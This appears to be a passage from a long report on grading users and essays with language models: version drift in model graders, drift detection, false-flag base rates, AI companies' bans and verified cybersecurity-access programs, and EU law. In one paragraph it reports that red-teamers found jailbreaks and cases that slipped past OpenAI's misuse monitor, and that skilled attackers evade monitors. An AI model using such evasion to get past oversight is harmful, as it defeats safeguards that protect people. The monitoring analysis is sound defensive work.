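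Many of these changes can cancel out in a large pool of raters. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that raters graded some essay traits more harshly over time and others more generously. The estimated total effect on students' scores was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

A model that stays the same, with the same instructions, doesn't get tired or pick up habits from the cases it graded last week. But when a company replaces the model, any change in standard affects every new grade at once. When one person on a team of human graders is replaced, the others can still apply the old standard.

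### Five updates to essay graders

Sunkavalli's twelve essay graders included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same developer. In all five pairs, the two models gave the same 977 Portuguese essays different average scores.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
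| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the shift was unpredictable even within one product line. Sonnet graded more generously after one update and much more harshly after the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between grading two equally good classes, the second class would have scored 133 points lower, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Sunkavalli ran all the models through one hosting platform, so changes to the platform's software may have caused part of the shifts.

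The models' agreement with human graders also clearly changed in four of the five cases, although he had predicted that updates would change the models' severity but leave agreement about the same. So a company that tracks only agreement with its analysts would probably notice a large change, but it wouldn't learn whether the new model was harsher or more lenient, which it needs to know to correct the grades.

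A newer grader is not necessarily a better one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared upgrades on four sets of judgments. Among the Qwen3 models, only moving from the smallest to the next size up brought a reliable improvement, and no upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next did.

### From 62% acceptable to 10%

The largest shifts are in peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. The models rated papers from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as acceptable.

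Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers acceptable. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated 10% of them acceptable. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In both comparisons, no paper went from unacceptable to acceptable.

Chance can't explain falls this large. When Guo ran the same version twice on a sample of 24 papers, at most five switched between acceptable and unacceptable. Even when told that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the sample acceptable and Opus 5.5 only 12%. OpenAI's models were steadier but harsh, rating between 0% and 29% of papers acceptable in every generation.

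The rankings changed much less. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. Opus 4.6 graded these papers more generously than human reviewers did, and Opus 5.5 graded them more strictly. The human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 30% of their reviews, compared with 58% for Opus 4.6 and 14% for Opus 5.5.

Guo also examined where the change came from by removing the scores from each version's written critiques and having both versions rate the critiques without seeing the papers. Averaged over the two raters, replacing the older critique with the newer one lowered the share rated acceptable by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. After the critiques were rewritten to remove evaluative wording, the newer Opus critiques listed a median of 27 faults per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones.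 Another model checked a sample of those faults and found that the papers supported more than 80% of them for each version. The newer version therefore seems to have been harsher partly because it noticed more real problems.

When a model grades an account for malicious intent using another model's summary, updating the summarizer may change the grades even if the grader stays the same. A better summarizer might list twelve suspicious commands where the old one listed five. A company has to treat a new summarizer as a change of grader and check whether the extra details point to malice.

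### When the order changes, or the scale collapses

Shifting every score by a fixed amount can correct for a model that has become uniformly harsher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows that some updates cause changes this can't correct. Zhang and Yang had older and newer versions of three open models score research proposals, then checked how much of the top 30% changed.

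| Update | Change in average | Share of the top 30% that changed | Increase over regrading with the same version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher, but possibly no change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column is needed because these models can also give different grades when they grade the same proposal twice. Most of the grade changes with Qwen and Mistral would have happened without an update.

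Gemma's new version was 0.80 standard deviations harsher than the old one on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. These changes largely cancelled out, so the average barely moved. A company watching only the average would have missed them, and could not have fixed them by applying the same correction to every grade.

Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written reasons were still specific to each proposal and it could still list their defects. A reviewer who read only those reasons would have had no reason to suspect that the score had become useless. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation. On a set of code reviews, the same version easily distinguished good work from bad, so a company has to test an update on its own task.

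These results also contradict the idea that newer models are always harsher. Qwen became more lenient, as did two of the five essay graders.

### How to tell whether the grader changed

When a company uses one model to continuously monitor the quality of another AI product and the average grade changes, the company needs to know quickly whether the grader is responsible. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to check, using an anchor set of 200 items that people have already graded. After every five new items, the grading model regrades a randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their human grades never change, so if the gap between the model's grades and the human grades changes, the grader must be the cause.

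The method decides when the change is too large to be chance by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the gap has moved in a certain direction. Each regraded anchor multiplies the stake:

new stake = old stake × (1 + size of bet × movement of the gap)

If the grader hasn't changed, the bets win nothing on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Li's main test used ten bets, one in each direction for five traits, so raising an alarm when any stake reaches 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. With a bet of size 1 and a steady movement of 0.1, the stake grows by 10% with each anchor and passes 100 after 49.

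A second set of bets raises an alarm if the product's own scores fall. If only that alarm goes off, the method attributes the fall to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the method attributes the fall to the grader.

Li tested the method on simulated streams built from real grades. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on answers from AI assistants and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Another test on the assistants' answers kept the same grading model but made its instructions stricter. The method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other 10.

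The method's accuracy depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one regrading every 20 items, it wrongly attributed a simulated change of grader to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The harsher grades triggered the alarm for product changes long before enough anchors had been regraded.

Li also tried what he describes as the industry's usual practice, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. It gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Repeated testing is the reason. Even 27 independent tests at that level would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm:

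1 − 0.95^27 ≈ 0.75

For user grades, the incoming accounts take the place of the product. An alarm from the accounts alone would mean that either the users or the detectors selecting them had changed. An alarm from the anchors could mean a new model or new instructions, but it wouldn't rule out a change in the users too. In half of Li's 120 runs with stricter instructions, the product had also got worse, and the method's rule reports only the change in the grader in such cases.

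### Could a changed grader explain the ARiES rise?

The share of attackers at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise to riskier behaviour and perhaps better detection. We can calculate how much harsher a grader would have to become to produce the same rise.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both halves, and the medium tier starts at the same score. If 33.5% of accounts are above that cut-off, it lies 0.43 standard deviations above the average. If 56.1% are above it, it lies 0.15 below the average. The average must therefore have risen by:

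0.43 + 0.15 = 0.58 standard deviations

(The rounded figures of 33% and 56% give 0.59.) A shift of this size would produce the whole rise, but the calculation is not evidence that one happened. Model updates can cause shifts this large, since two of Sunkavalli's five updates caused larger ones relative to the spread of the human scores. But those updates affected the entire score, while Claude's skill grade is only one part of ARiES.

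The skill grade's maximum is unpublished, but it would be 8.75 points if the four parts of the 35-point threat component counted equally. If the total score also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average skill grade would have to rise by 5.8 points, two-thirds of its range, to account for the whole rise. Drift in the skill grade alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. Smaller shifts in several model-graded parts could more easily add up to the rise, because safety classifiers also contribute to the score.

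The skill grade can't have drifted if one fixed version of Claude graded every account with the same instructions, but Guru and colleagues don't say whether that was the case. They describe ARiES as a new method, so they may well have graded the whole year's accounts together. Even then, the classifiers' scores could have come from different versions of the classifiers if Anthropic saved the scores when it first detected each account.

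A fixed grader wouldn't rule out a change in where the accounts came from. Anthropic found them through both automated safeguards and its investigators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the accounts from automated detection and 70% of those from investigators were at medium risk or above throughout the year. If investigators found 10% of the accounts in the first half and 65% in the second, the overall share would be:

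First half: 0.90 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 34%

Second half: 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 70% = 56%

This reproduces the rise almost exactly, with no change in the grader or in the attackers within either group.

Anthropic could test both explanations by having one version of Claude regrade all 832 accounts with the dates hidden, then comparing the two halves of the year separately for each source. If the rise remained within each source, a change in the attackers would be a much more convincing explanation. Even then, the later logs may contain better work by a more capable Claude, which the grader could mistake for the attacker's skill.

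### Keeping grades comparable

The simplest protection is to keep using one version of the model with one set of instructions, and to record both with every grade. This can't last forever. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, by Guo's count, and Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through his study. A company that grades with its own model can keep an old version running longer than a customer can, but it misses any improvements in newer versions, so it will eventually want to switch.

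Both versions should grade the same anchor set before the switch. Exam organisations run a similar check on human raters. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) discusses rescoring papers from an earlier exam to see whether the current raters have drifted. Detecting a change between two models doesn't require experts' grades, but deciding which model is closer to the experts does.

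In Sunkavalli's test, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100. A company can estimate the number it needs from the smallest shift that matters to it (d) and the standard deviation of the changes in individual grades (s):

number of cases ≈ (2.8 × s / d)²

If the changes in individual accounts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a company needs about 71 accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift in a 100-point risk score. It would need four times as many to detect a shift half as large.

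The choice of cases can distort the result in either direction. Gemma's update looked nearly three times as harsh on Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors as on the wider set of proposals. The update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shifted grades less on the anchors (0.45 standard deviations) than on the wider set (0.73). A company should therefore also compare the two versions on a random sample of recent accounts, with enough borderline ones to see how many would cross each cut-off.

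The company's next step depends on the kind of change. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding a model whose scores have collapsed, and regrading the cases or keeping the old model if the order of the cases has changed. If only the average has moved, the company can adjust the scores or the cut-offs. When a new version scores every account 8 points higher, a cut-off of 60 becomes 68. Without that adjustment, the update could raise a user's score from 55 to 63, past the cut-off, when the user has done nothing new. In practice, adjustment rarely corrects the whole difference. Between the two GPT versions, disagreement about which proposals passed fell from 33% to 19% after the scores were adjusted.

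Guo also reset the cut-off another way, by letting each version select its own top 30% of papers. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 when he used their raw ratings, but their selections didn't reliably move closer to the human reviewers' scores. Selecting a fixed share would suit a review queue, where staff can read only a fixed number of accounts each day. It would be a poor way to measure risk over time, because it would flag 30% of accounts even if the number of attackers doubled.

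## When is a grade good enough to act against a user?

A grade can be accurate enough to decide which accounts staff should read first but far too inaccurate to justify a ban. Malicious users are rare, so a model that seldom misjudges an innocent user may still flag many more innocent users than malicious ones. A flag should first lead to steps the company can quickly undo. A ban should wait until a person has found evidence of what the user did.

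### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company has a million accounts and 1,000 of them are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%. Its model flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

share of flags that are right = 900 / 10,890 ≈ 8%

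The model grades 99% of all accounts correctly, yet 92% of the accounts it flags are innocent.

Catching more attackers hardly helps. If the model caught all 1,000, the share of correct flags would rise only to 9%. The false flags are the problem. For 90% of the flags to be right while the model still catches 900 attackers, it can wrongly flag only 100 innocent accounts:

100 / 999,000 ≈ 0.01%

That is a hundredth of the original rate. The share of accounts that are malicious matters just as much, and companies don't know it precisely. If 10,000 of the million accounts were malicious, 48% of the original model's flags would be correct.

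A false-flag rate as low as 0.01% is hard to prove. When a test produces no errors, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the number of cases, so the company would have to test 30,000 innocent accounts without a single false flag. The company could more easily investigate a random sample of the flagged accounts and count how many are innocent. If about 90% of flags are right, 300 investigations would measure that share to within 3 or 4 percentage points, but they wouldn't show how many attackers the model had missed.

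A second check can make flags much more reliable, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a second rater is as accurate as the first and regrades the 10,890 flagged accounts. If its mistakes are independent, it confirms the flags on 810 attackers and about 100 innocent users, so 89% of the confirmed flags are right. If it repeats half of the first rater's false flags, it confirms the flags on 810 attackers and about 5,000 innocent users, and only 14% are right. A reviewer who starts from the model's summary of the account is likely to repeat some of the model's mistakes.

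False flags can also delay the detection of malicious users, as OpenAI acknowledges. At ten minutes each, reading all 10,890 cases would take one person about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of work, and the 900 attackers would be scattered among them. In OpenAI's deliberately hard test, the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor caught 88.8% of the model's high-risk or harmful answers, but only 24.1% of its flags on answers were correct.

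### Bans, appeals and reversals at Anthropic

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. In the next six months, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
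| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

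The last column doesn't measure the error rate, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans instead of 42,000. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But some won't bother, especially if they can open an account with another company.

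The same number of reversals can come from very different numbers of mistakes. If a company wrongly bans 10,000 people, 4% of them appeal and half of the appeals succeed, it reverses 200 bans. It also reverses 200 if it wrongly bans 1,000 people, 40% of them appeal and half of the appeals succeed.

Whether a decision is reversed also depends on the reviewer. A second reviewer who reads the same log and model-written summary as the first will often reach the same conclusion, even if it is wrong. An innocent user may be unable to prove what they meant to do. Some reversals may also be second chances for users who did break a rule.

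Many of the bans also had nothing to do with skill or intent. Anthropic's reasons for banning an account include breaches of its terms of service and opening the account from an unsupported location. The ARiES study covered 832 accounts from a whole year, equal to less than 0.06% of the bans in the second half of 2025 alone, although it left out accounts with too little detail.

Anthropic's totals don't separate these reasons, so they are almost useless for judging Claude's grades of users. A breakdown by reason would help. To estimate the error rate, Anthropic would need new investigators to examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

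### How OpenAI handles suspicious security work

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its safety rules. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request.

At first, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking. This is a fairly mild response to an uncertain grade, because an innocent user still gets some help. But an affected account could lose access to the newer model until its owner verified their identity, and OpenAI admitted that the classifiers might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

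OpenAI recognised that verification wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases. This was sensible because checking a request only requires judging whether that help is dangerous, while checking an account can turn a few ambiguous requests into a lasting judgment about a person.

OpenAI refers to a seven-day suspension period for firms that build products on its models, and tells anyone who needs access sooner to contact support. It says that when it can suspend a single user instead of the whole organisation, it does so after human review and warnings.

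The checks became stricter in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For higher-risk accounts, Astra refuses more requests and OpenAI's monitoring systems can read more context. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes these users as "flagged as potentially high risk", which suggests that the company doesn't need to be confident that they mean harm. OpenAI warned that the new checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, but didn't estimate how often.

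### Two programs for verified users

Like Anthropic, OpenAI now blocks fewer requests from verified security professionals. It launched its program as Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, and now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI's overview lists two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced testing. Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October 2026.

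| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive work | Blue, for individuals and organisations | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations |
| Penetration testing and writing exploits | Red, for organisations only | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users |
| The most sensitive access | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that requires separate approval | Specialized Access to test systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users and a review involving the US government |
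| What individuals need | To be 18 or over, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | A paid plan, government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
| Testing a client's systems | Allowed if the client has authorised it | Requires a second approval |

When Anthropic decides whom to trust with dangerous capabilities, it relies on documents that someone outside the conversation can check, which are much better evidence of skill than a chat log. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can submit an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs, among other things, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, as well as a recent test report, contract or client reference.

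Monitoring continues after verification. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's page, the program requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Anthropic also keeps users' data to detect misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. At every tier, it prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

Verified users can still be blocked. Anthropic warns that, while it refines its safeguards, Claude may refuse work that a user's tier allows. OpenAI's Blue approval doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an individual defender who passes every check still faces that model's standard restrictions.

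### What identity checks fix, and whom they exclude

An identity check mainly changes the base rate. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for exploits, and 100 of them are malicious. The model again catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, so about 48% of the users it flags are malicious. Then 90% of the honest users prove who they are, and the company handles them separately. If no attacker gets through the check, about 90% of the flagged users among everyone else are malicious.

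| Unverified users | Honest | Malicious | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before verification | 9,900 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 48% |
| After verification | 990 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The model hasn't improved at all. Most of the people it used to flag by mistake have left the group.

This is a large benefit, but it has a drawback for the 990 honest users who remain. Each is as likely as before to be falsely flagged, and reviewers have now learned that nine in ten flagged users are guilty. The ten who are falsely flagged may find it harder to get a fair hearing than when about half of all flagged users were innocent.

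Some people will have stayed out of the programs by choice because they don't want to hand over a passport or let a company keep their data. Others can't join. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18, and both programs exclude people who can't pay for a plan. Freelance penetration testers who apply as individuals can't get either company's penetration-testing tier, and a new testing firm may not meet Anthropic's requirement of a year's business registration.

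Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are reasonable ways to keep dangerous tools from spreading, but they have nothing to do with whether the applicant has done anything wrong. A refusal should therefore never count as evidence of malice in a later investigation.

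Verification systems also make mistakes. In a version of its help page from before September 2026, OpenAI told applicants that they couldn't retry or appeal a failed verification, and that support staff couldn't explain the result. On the same page, OpenAI apologised to individuals who had lost Daybreak Blue through its own technical error, but asked them to reapply and didn't guarantee that they would get it back. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days.

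Knowing who someone is also doesn't show what they are doing today, so Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A requirement like this would have forced GTG-1002's operators to fake or steal evidence instead of just making a claim.

### When to act before the facts are clear

Scale is one reason to act on imperfect grades. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in six months, about 63,000 a day, and no company could investigate each case as thoroughly as Anthropic investigated GTG-1002. Attacks can also move faster than investigators. Claude took only hours to carry out one of that group's break-ins, so an analyst who read the log two days later would have been too late to stop it.

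The harm from an attack may also be so much worse than the harm from a mistake that acting on a small chance is worthwhile. If p is the probability that the user is malicious, acting does more good than harm when:

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm to an innocent user

Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the company should act:

p = harm to an innocent user / (harm to an innocent user + harm prevented)

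Suppose an immediate ban would prevent 300 units of harm if the user is malicious and cause 100 if the user is innocent (the numbers are invented). The ban would then be expected to prevent more harm than it causes if the probability that the user is malicious is above 100/400, or 25%. This threshold would be far lower for a catastrophic attack, which seems to justify banning hundreds of innocent people to stop one attacker.

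This argument is flawed because it compares a ban only with doing nothing. The company could instead pause the account until an analyst has read the log. Suppose a pause does an innocent user only 5 units of harm and prevents 290 of the 300.

| Choice | Extra harm prevented | Extra harm to an innocent user | Lowest probability that justifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause instead of doing nothing | 290 | 5 | 5/295 ≈ 2% |
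| Ban at once instead of pausing | 10 | 95 | 95/105 ≈ 90% |

The danger of the attack justifies a pause on weak evidence, but it barely strengthens the case for an immediate ban, because the pause already prevents most of the harm. This reasoning assumes a fast review. If the pause lasts three weeks, an innocent user may lose a contract, and 5 units is then too low an estimate of the harm to that user.

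Even a correct ban may prevent less harm than a company hopes. OpenAI lists banned users returning under new identities as a remaining risk. It also predicted in February that many providers would soon offer models capable of serious security work, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The first argument against acting on grades is that some people will lose their accounts by mistake. Somebody who uses a coding agent all day may be unable to do their job without it. Their colleagues can lose access too, because Anthropic sometimes pauses a whole organisation over unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing. They can request a review, but Anthropic warns on its appeals page that responses are slower than normal.

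Wrongly blocking a defender also weakens security. OpenAI argues that defenders have a "narrowing window" to prepare before attackers use AI at scale. If so, blocking a hospital's security team for a week could do more damage than letting a low-skilled criminal ask a few more questions.

Grading mistakes also affect some users more than others. Models judge some dialects more harshly, so some people may get worse grades for the same behaviour. Monitoring also favours attackers who know how to hide. In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, outside testers found 132 confirmed cases that it should have blocked but didn't, and the more skilled teams were quicker to find jailbreaks that worked on every test prompt. A monitor may therefore miss an expert criminal but flag an honest penetration tester, who has no reason to disguise anything.

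Secrecy makes wrong grades harder to correct. Companies have good reason not to reveal exactly how they detect misuse, because attackers would adapt. But users can't respond to a suspicion without knowing what it is, and those silently given a weaker model may not know they are under suspicion. When OpenAI began rerouting requests, only an early test version of its command-line tool showed an in-product notice, though other clients were due to follow within days. After a backlash on the same issue, Anthropic promised to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

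A company can usually explain a decision without revealing its detection methods. It could tell a user, "Your account scanned 30 networks, and we found no sign that their owners had agreed." The user could then send contracts showing that the owners had agreed. The company wouldn't have to say which classifier flagged the scanning or what the score was.

### What EU law requires

Two European laws matter most here: the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers how online services moderate what users provide, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers how organisations use personal data.

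Every service the DSA covers must apply its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. A hosting service, which stores information for its users, must also normally give reasons when it suspends an account over content that is illegal or breaks its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision.

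Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small companies. They must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome of each complaint, so a platform can't leave a rejection entirely to a model. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding.

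These rules apply much less clearly to private conversations with an AI. Anthropic treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the DSA. A published chat looks much more like platform content than a private coding session does. A person banned over a private session may therefore have no right to complain under the DSA.

The GDPR applies more widely, because it covers personal data in any type of service. It covers a coding tool's log if the log relates to an identifiable person. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human get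 involved.

Whether Article 22 protects a banned user depends partly on how significant the ban is. Losing an account used for recipes probably isn't significant enough, but a freelance programmer who loses an essential tool has a much stronger argument.

Courts have also looked at whether a person really made the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's decisions to remove several drivers from its app for suspected fraud were automated, because staff involvement was little more than symbolic. In December that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company whose reviewers approve nearly every "malicious" grade after a glance could face the same objection.

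People can also ask how an automated decision was reached. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that they are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, so "Our system detected a violation" would be a very poor answer. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough either, and a company that claims a trade secret may have to let a regulator or court weigh that claim.

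Article 22 of the GDPR may become weaker, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use its contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. Neither the DSA nor the GDPR sets a minimum accuracy for grades of users, so a company can give reasons, hear complaints and still rely on a model that is usually wrong about the people it flags.

### From the review queue to the police

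A company needs a different standard of proof for each use of a grade. The figures below are judgments about how much harm mistakes do, and a company should adjust them to its own service.

| Use of the grade | Evidence needed | Can a model decide alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering a review queue | Any grade that does better than chance | Yes |
| Stopping one answer, or pausing an account for a day or two | A chance of a few percent if the harm would be severe, and much more if it would be minor | Yes, if the user gets a notice and a quick review |
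| Restricting an account for weeks | More likely than not that the user is misusing it | No |
| Banning an account | At least a 90% chance that the user broke a serious rule | No |
| Reporting a user to the police | Specific evidence of a threat to someone | No |

A model whose flags are right 8% of the time is very useful for a review queue. If the base rate is 0.1%, a reviewer who picked accounts at random would find one attacker in every 1,000, while a reviewer who read only flagged accounts would find about 83 in every 1,000. A skill grade could also help order the queue, but it shouldn't have much weight because there is so little evidence that it is accurate.

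Stopping one answer is mostly a judgment about the content, so the model can often avoid grading the person. A pause does affect the person, and it should end automatically after a fixed time if nobody has reviewed the case, so that a backlog doesn't lead to a long punishment based on a weak suspicion. For the same reason, a company shouldn't restrict someone for weeks on an automated grade, even if it calls the restriction temporary.

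Civil courts often decide cases on whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. That would be too low a standard for bans, because a company could meet it and still be wrong about nearly half the people it banned. Courts also hear both sides before deciding, while a company usually hears from the user only afterwards. Even if each ban is 90% likely to be correct, a company that bans 1,000 people will wrongly ban about 100, so it still needs an appeal process in which a new reviewer examines the original log without relying on the first decision.

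A ban should be based on what the user did, since being technically skilled isn't against the rules. Stolen passwords in a log, an extortion note or repeated break-ins at unrelated companies are good grounds. With evidence that clear, a reviewer can be 90% confident within minutes and has no reason to wait.

Reporting users to the police is the hardest case because violent attackers are so rare. Imagine a service with 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. A model that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else would produce about 10,000 false flags, more than 1,000 for each correct one. That false-flag rate is far too high for police reports, even though it was low enough for bans in the first example.

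A company need not wait until it is 90% sure that an attack will happen. Many people who plan attacks never carry them out, and a report can be right even when no attack would have followed. The evidence should be something the user wrote or did, such as naming a victim, describing a method or trying to get a weapon. By this standard, the looser criteria OpenAI adopted after the Tumbler Ridge attack are reasonable, as long as trained staff have read the conversation.

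In the EU, a company doesn't always get to choose whether to report a user. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a low standard, but it has to come from information about a crime, and a high score from a model hardly counts as such information without the messages it was based on.

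The report should quote those messages and say what staff have checked, what they don't know and whether the user might have been writing fiction. It should leave out the model's score, because an officer who reads "malicious, 0.8" may take it for an 80% chance of violence. The real chance could be less than 1 in 1,000 when the model is grading 100 million users.
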